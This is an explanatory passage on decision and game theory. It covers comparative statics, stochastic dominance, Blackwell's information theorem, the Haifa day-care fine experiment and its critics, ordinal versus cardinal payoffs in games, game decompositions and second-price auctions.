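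Single crossing depends only on how the agent ranks the options, so ordinal utility is enough. Suppose the low and high choices have utilities of 1 and 4 at t, and of 10 and 12 at t′. The difference shrinks from 3 to 2, so f doesn't have increasing differences, but the agent prefers the high choice at both t and t′. The family buying bread violates single crossing, because when bread meals cost $1.50 it prefers four to three, but when they cost $1 it prefers three to four.

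*A Comment on “Monotone Comparative Statics”* (Amir and Rietzke, 2025) weakens the conditions further for the many practical questions that compare only two regimes. In one example, a polluting monopolist chooses its output and its research spending, and faces either a tax that rises with emissions or a subsidy that rises with research. The paper places a third case between these two, in which the government does nothing. Suppose that emissions depend only on output and rise with it, and that output and research reinforce each other in this middle case. The government can then conclude, without knowing the firm's profit function, that the monopolist will choose at least as much of both under the subsidy as under the tax.

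Single crossing is less reliable when the agent is unsure of her situation. Suppose she thinks two situations are equally likely. In one, her gain from the higher choice is 5 at t and 1 at t′. In the other, it is −3 at t and −2 at t′. Neither gain changes sign, so single crossing holds in each situation. But her average gain falls from 1 to −0.5, so she switches to the lower choice when t rises to t′. *Comparative risk attitude and the aggregation of single-crossing* (2025) discusses a further condition on the ratios of such gains that rules this out. Increasing differences avoids this problem because if the gain grows in every situation, the average grows too.

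### Gambles that a whole class of agents would choose

We can also compare gambles without knowing an agent's utility function. Take two lotteries:

- A pays $10 or $30, with a 50% chance of each.
- B pays nothing with a chance of 30%, $10 with a chance of 30% and $30 with a chance of 40%.

The chance of getting at least $10 is 100% with A and 70% with B, and the chance of getting at least $30 is 50% with A and 40% with B. When one lottery gives at least as good a chance as another of reaching every sum, economists say that it first-order stochastically dominates the other. The difference in expected utility between A and B is

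EU(A) − EU(B) = 0.3[u(10) − u(0)] + 0.1[u(30) − u(10)]

The 0.3 and 0.1 are how much more likely A is than B to pay at least $10 and at least $30. If u increases with money, both brackets are positive and the agent prefers A. The general theorem is that one lottery first-order dominates another if and only if every expected-utility maximiser with an increasing u considers it at least as good. Dominance is necessary for this agreement because if B gave the better chance of reaching some sum, such as the price of a train ticket home, someone who cared about almost nothing except getting home would choose B.

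Now compare two lotteries with the same average:

- C pays $40 or $60, with a 50% chance of each.
- D pays $20 or $80, with a 50% chance of each.

Neither dominates the other in the first-order sense, because C gives the better chance of at least $40 and D the better chance of at least $80. To rank them, we have to narrow the admissible class to functions that are concave as well as increasing, which means that an extra dollar never adds more utility than the dollar before it. These agents dislike risk. For them,

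EU(C) − EU(D) = ½[u(40) − u(20)] − ½[u(80) − u(60)]

Each bracket is the utility of an extra $20, but the first starts from a lower sum, so it is at least as large as the second and the agent never prefers D. Economists say that C second-order stochastically dominates D. The general test for second-order dominance compares how far each lottery falls short of a target sum on average, for every possible target. With a target of $50, the average shortfall is $5 for C and $15 for D. All agents with increasing concave utility consider one lottery at least as good as another if and only if the first lottery's average shortfall is no larger than the second's at every target.

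The two theorems leave many pairs of options unranked. For example, a certain $45 has a smaller shortfall than C at a target of $45 but a larger one at $60. A very cautious person would take the $45, while a slightly cautious one would take C. Both theorems also assume expected utility, so they don't directly cover people who choose as in Allais's example. However, most rival theories of choice under risk also respect first-order dominance.

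### When one source of information is better for everyone

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved a similar result about information. Suppose an inspector has to decide whether to ship or discard a battery, which may be sound or faulty. One test gives the right answer 90% of the time, whichever the battery is. A second test is right 74% of the time. Anyone who has the first test can imitate the second by reversing the first test's answer at random in a fifth of cases, since

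0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The inspector can therefore do at least as well with the first test as with the second, whatever she wants and however common she thinks faults are. Blackwell's theorem states that one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision-maker if and only if someone could produce the second source's reports by adding random noise to the first's. The harder half to prove is that if adding noise to the first source's reports can't produce the second's, then the second source is strictly better for some decision.

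A third test shows that two sources can't always be ranked. It detects every faulty battery but also reports 40% of sound ones as faulty. Suppose half of all batteries are faulty. An inspector who minds both mistakes equally prefers the 90% test, because it is wrong in 10% of cases and the third test in 20%. For another inspector, shipping a faulty battery costs 100 and discarding a sound one costs 1. With the 90% test, she would discard every battery, because even those reported as sound have a 10% chance of being faulty. Her average cost would be 0.5 per battery. With the third test, she can safely ship the batteries reported as sound, which reduces her average cost to 0.2.

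Blackwell's theorem does not apply to people who care about the information itself, such as a patient who would rather not know how long she has to live. It also assumes that nobody else changes their behaviour because the inspector is better informed, which is often false in games.

### The day-care fine

In a well-known field experiment, people did the opposite of what the proof about the charge predicts. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m. If parents came late, a teacher had to wait with the child, and the parents' contract didn't mention any consequence. For the first four weeks, the researchers only recorded late pick-ups. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. This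 was a little under $3. The monthly fee was 1,400 shekels, and a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The money went to the owner, not to the teacher who stayed behind. At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

If we average Gneezy and Rustichini's figures across centres, the number of late pick-ups per centre per week was:

| | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | First weeks of the fine (5–8) | Whole period of the fine (5–16) | After the fine (17–20) |
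|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness about doubled in the six centres with the fine and stayed high after they dropped it. It rose in all six, while the centres without a fine had no significant trend.

The algebra is valid, so if the records are accurate, one of the assumptions must be false of these parents. Ten shekels now and then is too little to put a family in the position of the bread buyers, so the false assumption is probably that v stays the same. Here v(a) is what being late a times is worth to a parent, apart from the fine. It includes the convenience, her fear of what the centre might do about it, and any discomfort she feels at keeping a teacher waiting. The fine may have changed her fear, her discomfort or both.

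Gneezy and Rustichini first suggest that the fine changed what parents expected. They describe a game with two types of owner, one who can exclude a child and one who can do nothing worse than charge a fine. Parents don't know which type they have, so they limit their lateness. Once the owner announces a fine, they conclude that she is the mild type, and they still believe this after she withdraws it. Suppose a late pick-up saves a parent trouble worth 15 shekels, but the risk of exclusion is as bad for her as losing 20. She comes on time. The fine then convinces her that the worst she faces is a charge of 10, so she gains 5 by being late, and when the fine ends she gains 15. Her desires stay the same while her beliefs change, and v depends on both because it is the value of a choice given what she expects to follow from it.

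Gneezy and Rustichini also consider an explanation based on social norms. Before the fine, parents may have seen the teacher's waiting as a kindness they shouldn't exploit. The fine turned it into a service with a price, which they could buy as often as they liked without guilt. This explanation gave the paper its title, but it doesn't easily account for the last four weeks, when the service was free again and parents might have gone back to treating it as a favour. Gneezy and Rustichini have to add a further norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity". They find some support in another experiment, in which they paid students to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. Students who received a tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than those who received nothing per answer.

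Another possibility is that each parent's lateness depends on everyone else's. Once a teacher has to stay for one child, a second late parent makes almost no extra work for the centre. There may then be one stable pattern in which nearly everyone is punctual and another in which many come late, and the fine may have moved parents from the first to the second. Gneezy and Rustichini concluded that they couldn't use their data to decide between the explanation based on information and the one based on norms.

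The parents' moral motives alone don't explain why lateness rose. The original proof applies to a parent who hates to inconvenience teachers, as long as she hates it equally with and without the fine. The prediction that a fine reduces lateness can hold even if the fine changes her guilt somewhat. In the model in *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026), a fine of t per unit eases the conscience of consumers who know that the revenue is returned, but only by a share κ of the fine. They pay the whole fine, so it still deters them by (1 − κ)t per unit, and the paper acknowledges that its model can't explain the day-care result. A fine of 10 shekels would have to remove more than 10 shekels' worth of guilt for lateness to rise through reduced guilt alone.

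*Review of behavioral economics models of the altruistic crowding‐out effect* (Bruers, 2024) covers about a dozen models in which a reward reduces helpful behaviour, which economists call crowding out. In all of them people maximise expected utility. So the day-care result, if it is sound, is evidence against a fixed v, not against utility maximisation. But if we let v change with the charge in any way, we can no longer predict how anyone will respond to a fine. It is more useful to ask what people would learn from the change in terms. Parents may learn a good deal from a new fine about the owner and about what counts as acceptable. They probably learn less when an existing fine rises from 10 shekels to 20, so the simple prediction should be safer there. Gneezy and Rustichini expected that a large enough fine would reduce lateness.

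### How often do incentives backfire?

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein doubted the day-care data. In *Discussion of 'Behavioral Economics'* (2005), quoted by Econlib, he reported that nobody had checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records, and that a request to talk to the teachers had been refused. Gneezy and Rustichini responded in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005) by repeating the experiment at ten centres over 18 weeks. This time they recorded each family's lateness, and the managers agreed that Rubinstein could call them. Lateness rose again in the six centres with a fine, and rose further after the fine ended. The increase was larger among families who had already often been late. The replication makes a fluke or careless record-keeping less likely, but it is weaker evidence than an independent one because the same two researchers ran it.

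In France, a fine for late pick-ups had the expected effect. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, studied the town of Asnières-sur-Seine, which began fining late parents at its 32 children's centres in January 2013. Late pick-ups fell by about 40%, from an estimated 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The 2012 estimate comes from the 11 centres with usable records, and there was no comparison group. Lateness rose at three of those 11 centres. The scheme also differed from the one in Haifa in several ways. Parents helped to design it, and the town explained that it was introduced because lateness caused trouble for staff. The fine was between €1 and €10 per quarter-hour, depending on family income, and the town warned that it might exclude the children of persistently late parents. That warning left parents unsure of the worst that could happen, so the French result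 fits the information explanation, but it fits the norms explanation equally well.

Reviews disagree about how common crowding out is. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes's *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* surveyed fifty experiments and often found crowding out, though in rarer cases incentives strengthened people's other motives. IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities* reports that early studies often found crowding out, while more recent work finds that incentives succeed in many cases. *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg, 2025) combined experiments in which 2,894 farmers, fishers and other users of natural resources made 44,540 decisions about conservation. Payments increased conservation on average, and there was no sign of crowding out after the payments stopped. These were experimental games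 rather than real payment schemes, and Vorlaufer and colleagues are cautious about how far the finding extends.

Sometimes the simple prediction holds but people hardly care about the incentive. In the field experiment in *Scaling Charitable Incentives* (2025), paying people to walk raised their daily count by 1,006 steps compared with a control group. Paying a charity on their behalf raised it by 170, too few to distinguish from chance. The proof about the charge allows for people not responding at all, so neither result contradicts it. But someone designing a reward still has to find out whether people want it, and leaving v unspecified doesn't help with that.

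*Do private incentives crowd out public good donations?* (2025) gives more direct evidence that v can change. In its experiment, people received a private incentive to donate, but only up to a fixed threshold. Someone who already gave more than the threshold earns the maximum reward without changing her donation, so if v stays fixed, that donation is still her best choice. Yet donations fell by 13% in this group. The paper's explanation is that the incentive reduced the marginal utility of giving, meaning that an extra dollar given was worth less to these donors than before.

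## Which features of the payoffs matter for how a game is played?

The proof about the rubbish charge held everything except the charge fixed. In a game, other players' choices matter too, and those depend on payoffs that an observer may know just as little about. Often a few comparisons between payoffs are enough to predict what everyone will do, but in some games the prediction depends on exact ratios. Some features that stand out in a table of payoffs, such as which outcome has the largest total, have no effect on play.

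### The Prisoner's Dilemma without numbers

Game theorists often use letters for the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. T, for temptation, is the payoff for defecting while the other player cooperates. R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P is the punishment for mutual defection, and S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a player who cooperates while the other defects.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
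|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | R, R | S, T |
| Alice defects | T, S | P, P |

The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma whenever T > R > P > S for both players. Defecting is strictly dominant because T > R and P > S. The letters could stand for 3, 2, 1 and 0, or for 1,000, 3, 2 and −50, and Alice would still defect. She needs no attitude to gambles, so ordinal utility is enough. Her reasons for ranking the outcomes this way don't matter either, although someone who cares about her partner may rank R above T, and then she is playing a different game. (This complicates the interpretation of experiments in which people cooperate.)

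The argument doesn't depend on how R compares with P. That comparison makes the game a dilemma, but it doesn't affect what either player does.

In 1966 Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer classified all the games in which two players have two strategies each and rank the four outcomes without ties. Each player has 24 possible rankings, so there are 576 possible tables. Many of these differ only by swapping the rows, columns or players, which leaves 78 distinct games. In 57 of them, at least one player has a strictly dominant strategy. If the other player expects her to use it, he can find his best reply from his own ranking, so the two rankings are enough to predict play. Another 12 games have two equilibria in which neither player randomises, as when two friends want to meet but favour different places, and we can't predict which equilibrium to expect from the rankings alone. The last nine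 resemble the game between the fugitive and the pursuer, in which one player wants to switch whatever the outcome.

### Where the ranking runs out

Suppose a passenger can buy a train ticket or travel without one, and an inspector can check the carriage or stay in the office. The passenger would rather pay if the inspector is going to check, and would rather not pay otherwise. The inspector wants to check only if the passenger hasn't paid. The passenger's payoffs are:

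| | Inspector checks | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger pays | a | b |
| Passenger doesn't pay | c | d |

Here a > c and d > b. Like the fugitive and the pursuer, these two have no equilibrium without randomising. In equilibrium the passenger must be indifferent, since otherwise she would choose one option for certain and the inspector would want to respond to it. If the inspector checks with probability q, she is indifferent when

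qa + (1 − q)b = qc + (1 − q)d

which rearranges to

q/(1 − q) = (d − b)/(a − c)

The right-hand side is a ratio of two payoff differences. The numerator is what she gains by not paying when nobody checks, and the denominator is what she saves by paying when somebody does. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities determine such ratios, which her ranking of the outcomes alone can't do. Narahari derives the same kind of formula for a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

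If a paid journey has utility 2 for her whether or not anyone checks, a free journey has 3 and a fine has 0, the ratio is 1/2 and the inspector checks a third of the time. If she dreads the fine so much that its utility is −8, the ratio is 1/10 and the inspector checks one time in eleven. She ranks the three outcomes in the same order in both cases.

The passenger's probability of paying the fare has to make the inspector indifferent, so we can find it in the same way from the inspector's payoffs. If the railway doubles the fine and the inspector doesn't care about the revenue, the equilibrium rate of inspection falls while the passenger pays the fare as often as before. In the rubbish example, a higher charge could only reduce the number of bags because the household was sure to pay it, whereas here the chance of paying the fine changes along with the fine.

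### A choice that the ranking cannot exclude

Gafarov and Salcedo (2014), in *Ordinal dominance and risk aversion*, use the example of a bet on whether Argentina or Germany will win the World Cup. With slightly different numbers, the payoffs are:

| | Argentina wins | Germany wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on Argentina | 3 | 0 |
| Don't bet | x | x |
| Bet on Germany | 0 | 3 |

The columns here are results of a football match, but they could equally be an opponent's moves. For any x between 0 and 3, the player ranks winning a bet first, not betting second and losing a bet last.

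Let q be the probability she assigns to Argentina winning. Betting on Argentina has an expected utility of 3q and betting on Germany has 3(1 − q), so the better bet is always worth at least 1.5. If x = 1, not betting is therefore never her best reply. Tossing a coin to choose a team would give her an expected utility of 1.5 whoever wins, so this mixed strategy strictly dominates not betting. If x = 2, not betting is best whenever q is between 1/3 and 2/3. The value of x reflects her attitude to risk. She will take a bet if she thinks her chance of winning is above 1/3 when x = 1, or above 2/3 when x = 2.

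Someone who knows only her ranking can't tell these cases apart, and so can't call it irrational not to bet. Börgers (1993), in *Pure Strategy Dominance*, worked out what such an observer can exclude in general. An action counts as rational on this approach if it is the best choice for some belief about the opponents and some von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function that fits the player's ranking. To test whether an action meets this standard, we consider each set of opponents' moves that the player might regard as possible. The action fails only if, for every such set, some single alternative is at least as good against every move in the set and better against at least one. Not betting passes, because if the player thinks either team could win, neither bet does at least as well as not betting in both cases. The test mentions no mixed strategies and uses only the ranking. (John Ledyard had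 published a similar result in 1986.)

The difference between a ranking and cardinal payoffs matters more when players reason about each other. A strategy is rationalisable if a player could choose it while believing that everyone is rational, that everyone believes this, and so on. In a two-player game, we can find the rationalisable strategies by deleting every strategy that is never a best reply, then every strategy that is never a best reply to what remains, until no more can be deleted. But to follow this reasoning, each player needs to know the other's attitude to risk. In one of Bonanno's examples, a player who knows only his opponent's ranking can't work out that one of her strategies is irrational, so he can't rule out his own reply to it. Bonanno thinks it "often (almost always?) very unrealistic" to expect players to know each other's von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences. According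 to Guarino and Ziegler's *Optimism and Pessimism in Strategic Interactions under Ignorance* (2021), Bonanno and Elias Tsakas have since shown that applying Börgers's test repeatedly gives the right predictions for players who know only one another's rankings and share a suitably weak standard of rationality.

Börgers's test is generous, since it excuses an action if even a very cautious person would choose it. Gafarov and Salcedo calculate how cautious she might have to be. For an outcome in the middle of her ranking, they divide what she would lose by dropping to the next outcome down by what she would gain by rising to the best one available. They call this ratio her timidity. For not betting, it is x/(3 − x). Let K be the number of her own actions or the number of her opponents' possible moves, whichever is smaller. If her timidity is always at least K − 1, no mixed strategy can dominate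 an action unless a pure strategy does. In the World Cup example K is 2, so the condition is

x/(3 − x) ≥ 1

or x ≥ 1.5, which is exactly where not betting becomes reasonable. With ten actions and ten possible moves, she would have to mind each step down at least nine times as much as she would enjoy a rise to the top. Few people are likely to be that cautious about everyday stakes. An observer who can assume that a player is only moderately averse to risk may therefore be able to exclude more than Börgers's test does, without knowing exactly what she wants.

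### Caution, optimism and unseen options

We can study how changes in a player's attitude to risk affect play even if we can't measure that attitude. Weinstein (2016), in *The Effect of Changes in Risk Attitude on Strategic Behavior*, keeps each player's ranking of the outcomes fixed and transforms the utilities. When players become more averse to risk, the set of rationalisable strategies can gain members but not lose them, and the reverse holds when they become fonder of risk. In the World Cup example, not betting becomes rationalisable as x rises past 1.5.

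Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *The comparative statics of dominance*, find all the transformations of a player's payoffs that never make an undominated strategy dominated in any finite game, and all those that never make a dominated strategy undominated. Apart from some degenerate cases, such as making all payoffs equal, the first kind must treat each column of the payoff table separately and make her more averse to risk within each column. The second kind must also treat each column separately, but make her less averse to risk. If we consider only dominance by pure strategies, her attitude to risk no longer matters, and any strictly increasing transformation of each column leaves the undominated strategies as they were.

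This result also helps when an observer doesn't know everything about the situation. For example, a player may be able to walk away with a payoff of w, even though the observer's table doesn't include that option. Her payoff from each outcome is then the larger of w and the number in the table. This protects her against bad results, which has the same effect as making her less averse to risk. A strategy that is strictly dominated in the table therefore remains dominated for her. Curello and colleagues conclude that a hidden option of this kind can't explain why someone would choose such a strategy.

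Players may also be unable to assign probabilities to what others will do. Guarino and Ziegler consider players who judge only which moves are possible. A pessimist judges each action by its worst possible outcome, and an optimist by its best. In the World Cup example, a pessimist who thinks either team could win doesn't bet, because the worst outcome is x if she doesn't bet and 0 if she does. An optimist always bets. Both predictions need only the ranking, and the optimist's is sharper than any prediction from Börgers's test. Guarino and Ziegler show that, in games where no player is ever indifferent between two of her own actions, common belief in optimism or in pessimism rules out everything that Börgers's test rules out, and may rule out more.

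*Preference, Rationalizability and Equilibrium* (Epstein, 1997) extends dominance and rationalisability to many kinds of players who don't maximise expected utility, including some who dislike bets with unknown odds. Epstein still assumes complete and transitive preferences, but admits that completeness is troubling here, since people unsure of the odds may have no settled preference.

### Changes that leave every incentive alone

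When Alice chooses between cooperating and defecting, she compares payoffs within one of Bob's columns. She can't choose the column. Suppose we add an amount g to her payoff that depends only on Bob's move b. Her new payoff from an action a is

u′(a, b) = u(a, b) + g(b)

and the difference between any two of her actions, a and a*, is

u′(a, b) − u′(a*, b) = u(a, b) − u(a*, b)

because g(b) cancels, just as v did in the proof about the charge. If she is unsure what Bob will do, the expected value of g is also the same for all her actions. Dominant strategies, best replies and equilibria therefore stay where they were, including equilibria in mixed strategies.

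Yet the change can turn the meaning of a game upside down. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Alice defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now suppose that both prisoners hate to be in someone's debt, and that it costs each of them 4 whenever the other keeps quiet. We subtract 4 from Alice's payoffs when Bob cooperates, and 4 from Bob's when Alice does:

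| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | −1, −1 | 0, 1 |
| Alice defects | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Alice still gains 2 by defecting if Bob cooperates and 1 if he defects, and the same is true for Bob, so both still defect. But neither can get more than 1 in the second table, so mutual defection is now the best outcome for both, and there is no dilemma.

An observer who only sees the prisoners defect can't tell which game they are playing. To find out, one would have to offer them a different choice, for example by asking Alice what she would give up to make sure that Bob keeps quiet. In the first game she would give up a good deal, since his silence raises her payoff from 1 to 5 when she defects, but in the second she would give up nothing.

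The result also requires that Alice's choice has no influence on Bob's. Suppose they play the first game repeatedly, with a probability δ of another round after each one, and both plan to cooperate until someone defects and to defect from then on. If Alice always cooperates, her expected total is 3/(1 − δ). If she defects at once, she gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more. In the second game, no value of δ makes cooperating as good as defecting, because mutual cooperation gives her −1 per round and mutual defection gives her 1. Amounts that depend only on the other player's move are irrelevant within a single round, but they matter when a player can affect that move through threats, promises or reputation.

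### Splitting a game into parts

Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010) build a general theory on this observation in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*. They represent each combination of strategies as a point, and join two points with a line if one player can get from one to the other by changing only her own strategy. They label each line with that player's gain from the change. Nash equilibria depend only on these gains, so Candogan and colleagues call two games strategically equivalent if the gains are the same in both.

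They then prove that every finite game is the sum of three components, and that there is only one way to make the split:

- The nonstrategic component gives each player an amount that depends only on the other players' moves.
- The potential component makes the players act as if they had a common objective. There is a single function of the outcome, called the potential, and whenever a player changes her strategy, the potential rises or falls by exactly what she gains or loses.
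- The harmonic component contains conflicts that go round in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

To make the split unique, they put each player's average payoff for every move by the others into the nonstrategic component. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, Alice gets an average of 4 if Bob cooperates and 1/2 if he defects. When we subtract these averages, and do the same for Bob, we have:

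| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | −1, −1 | −1/2, 1 |
| Alice defects | 1, −1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

This game has no harmonic component. We can set the potential at 0 when both players cooperate, 2 when only one defects and 3 when both do, so that each increase equals what a player gains by switching to defection. Alice and Bob therefore have the same incentives as a team whose objective is for both to defect. Mutual defection is bad for them only because of the nonstrategic component.

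A finite game with no harmonic component always has an equilibrium in which no player randomises, because no player can gain by moving away from the outcome with the highest potential. A game with no potential component almost never has such an equilibrium, but it always has an equilibrium in which every player chooses among her strategies with equal probability.

Candogan and colleagues' result on efficiency generalises the example of the prisoners who hate to be in debt. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. In any game with at least one pure-strategy equilibrium, we can make the pure equilibria exactly the Pareto optimal outcomes by changing only the nonstrategic component. The proof first adjusts the payoffs so that every player gets 0 at every pure equilibrium. It then subtracts a large enough amount from a player's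 payoffs wherever the others' moves don't belong to any equilibrium. Neither step changes any incentives. Everyone's incentives are therefore enough to find the equilibria, but not to determine whether the players would all prefer another outcome.

Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, use the split to study how players learn. They measured how close a game is to having no harmonic component, and tested learning algorithms that adjust their choices with experience and aim to do about as well as the best single action would have done. In randomly generated games, the algorithms rarely settled on an equilibrium when the measure was below 0.4, and mostly did when it was above 0.6. The measure was much lower for all-pay auctions, where even losing bidders pay, than for first- and second-price auctions. This fits the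 results for auctions, where the algorithms settled in first- and second-price auctions but not in all-pay ones.

But the split depends on the scale of each player's payoffs, which von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities leave open. Abdou, Pnevmatikos and colleagues (2020), in *Decomposition of Games*, give the example of matching pennies, in which one player wins 1 from the other if two coins match and loses 1 if they don't. This game is purely harmonic. Doubling the first player's payoffs doesn't change how either player should play, but the harmonic payoffs become 1.5 and −1.5, and both players now share a potential component of 0.5 and −0.5, which suggests some common interest in a game of pure conflict. Abdou and colleagues also show that the components change if we list one of a player's strategies twice. They propose a family of decompositions with weights that can be changed along with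 the game. The problem is less serious for bidders who all want profit, since money supplies a common unit. Where payoffs stand for unspecified preferences, we shouldn't treat the size of the potential component as a fact about how much the players' interests agree.

### Why payoffs cannot simply be added up

We can see the same problem if we try to find the best outcome by adding the players' payoffs. Here is the first version of the prisoners' game again, before and after we multiply Alice's payoffs by 10:

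| Outcome | Original payoffs | Total | Alice's payoffs × 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | 30, 3 | 33 |
| Only Alice defects | 5, 0 | 5 | 50, 0 | 50 |
| Only Bob defects | 0, 5 | 5 | 0, 5 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 2 | 10, 1 | 11 |

Alice's preferences are the same in both versions, including her preferences among gambles. Defecting is still dominant, so the equilibrium is still mutual defection. But the largest total payoff has moved from mutual cooperation to the outcome in which Alice goes free and Bob serves the longest sentence. If we had multiplied Bob's payoffs by 10 instead, the largest total would be for the outcome in which he goes free. Neither scale is more correct than the other, so we can't use the totals to decide which outcome is best for the two of them together.

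Narahari gives an example that is even more misleading. The row player's payoffs come first:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 27, −5 | 17, 0 |
| B | 19, −1 | 23, −3 |

The two players have completely opposed interests, even though the totals range from 17 to 22. If we subtract 17 from each of the row player's payoffs and halve the result, they become 5, 0, 1 and 3. These are exactly the column player's losses, so every total is now zero. The apparent gain from coordinating on the top-left outcome came from the choice of scale.

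Any such change preserves comparisons among one player's own payoffs. Both prisoners still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, whatever positive numbers we multiply their payoffs by. In repeated games, theorists often add the condition that 2R > T + S. All the payoffs in this condition belong to one player, and it means that she would rather cooperate with the other player for two rounds than take turns exploiting each other. We can rewrite it as R − S > T − R, which compares two differences on her own scale, so we need only her cardinal utilities to check it.

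To add up payoffs across players, we need further information that makes their units comparable. If the payoffs are sums of money, we can add them, but a larger total isn't necessarily better for the group.

### When a payoff depends on what the other player knows

All of this assumes that each cell contains the right number. Analysts usually enter the player's utility for the outcome that the pair of strategies produces. *Games in Preference Form and Preference Rationalizability* (Morris and Takahashi, 2012) shows that this number can be wrong even if we know exactly how the player would choose among lotteries.

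In their example, Ann and Bob can go to an old restaurant, go to a new one or stay at home. On a scale where staying at home is 0, the old restaurant has utility 12 for each of them and the new one has 15. Both say "yes" or "no" to the new restaurant. If both say yes, they go there. If both say no, they go to the old one. If they disagree, there is a two-thirds chance of the new restaurant and a one-third chance of the old one. Since 2/3 × 15 + 1/3 × 12 = 14, Ann's payoffs seem to be:

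| | Bob says yes | Bob says no |
|---|---|---|
| Ann says yes | 15 | 14 |
| Ann says no | 14 | 12 |

Saying yes appears to be strictly dominant. But Ann has never been to the new restaurant, and her 15 may be an average over several possibilities. Perhaps Bob has heard something about it. Suppose she thinks he is equally likely to say yes or no, and that the new restaurant will be worth 30 to her if he says yes and 0 if he says no. The average is still 15, and she still makes the same choices among lotteries. Her payoffs, given what each of Bob's answers would tell her, are now:

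| | Bob says yes | Bob says no |
|---|---|---|
| Ann says yes | 30 | 4 |
| Ann says no | 24 | 12 |

Saying yes has an expected utility of 17 and saying no has 18, so she says no. If Bob says yes, they still have a good chance of trying the restaurant. If he says no, her no keeps them from having a bad meal.

The dominance argument is still valid for any table whose entries account for what the other player's move would reveal, but the first table's entries did not. Morris and Takahashi therefore describe a game by the outcomes that follow from the players' strategies and the preferences players might have once they know what the others did. They call this a game in preference form. In the example, they assume that the new restaurant might be worth anything from 0 to 120. They also show how to convert such a game into an ordinary one with payoffs by adding a state for each extreme that a player's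 preferences could reach.

Those preferences need some limit. If Ann's tastes could vary in any way with Bob's answer, the reasoning would stop after one step, and knowing how Bob's preferences depend on hers would not help her predict what he will do.

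## How can rules be designed for people whose preferences are unknown?

An auctioneer, an employer or a town council can choose the rules that other people play by, but usually has to do so before finding out what those people want. These rules are called a game form, and the players' preferences turn it into a game. Economists call the study of how to choose the rules mechanism design. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), it began with Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1960 defined a mechanism as a system in which people send messages and a fixed rule assigns an outcome to every possible set of messages. A message may be a bid, a vote or a statement of how much a new bridge would be worth to you. People can lie in their messages, so in 1972 Hurwicz added the idea of incentive compatibility. A mechanism is incentive-compatible in this sense if reporting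 the truth is a dominant strategy for everyone.

### An auction that rewards honest bids

In a second-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid and the highest bidder wins, but the price is the second-highest bid. Let v be the most that a bidder would pay for the item, and let m be the highest bid among her rivals, which she doesn't know. She makes a profit of v − m if she wins and 0 if she loses. There are three cases:

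- If m is below v, a bid of v wins and earns her v − m. Every other winning bid earns the same, and a losing bid earns nothing.
- If m is above v, a bid of v loses and earns nothing. So does every other losing bid, and a winning bid costs her m − v.
- If m equals v, she earns nothing whether she wins or loses.

Suppose v = 10. If the best rival bid is 7, she earns 3 by bidding 10. She would also earn 3 by bidding 8 or 100, but with a bid of 6 she would lose the auction and earn nothing. If the best rival bid is 15, she earns nothing by bidding 10, and by bidding 16 she would pay 15 for something worth 10 to her. Her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays if she does, so bidding v is weakly dominant.

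The proof works for any v. It doesn't depend on the bidder's attitude to risk or her guesses about the other bidders, because v is a best bid against every m. If the winner had to pay her own bid, she would want to bid less than v, by an amount that depended on those guesses. William Vickrey, who described the second-price auction in 1961, thought bidders would benefit from "a considerable saving in mental strain" (quoted in *An Externality-Robust Auction*, Bartling and Netzer, 2014).

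The admissible utility functions here are those that increase with the bidder's own profit and depend on nothing else. The item's value to her, v, must also not depend on what her rivals know. Otherwise their bids could change v, just as Bob's answer changed what the new restaurant was worth to Ann.

### Bidding to raise the winner's price

Suppose the bidder expects a rival to bid 15, the item's value to the rival. If she bids 10, the rival pays 10 and profits by 5. If she bids 14, the rival profits by only 1, and she still earns nothing. She therefore gains by bidding 14 if she dislikes the rival's profit. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Alice's incentives stayed the same when we subtracted from her payoffs any amount that depended only on Bob's move. Here the rival's profit depends on the bidder's own bid, so disliking it changes her incentives. Bidding 14 is also risky, because if the rival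 bids only 12, she wins the item for 12 and loses 2.

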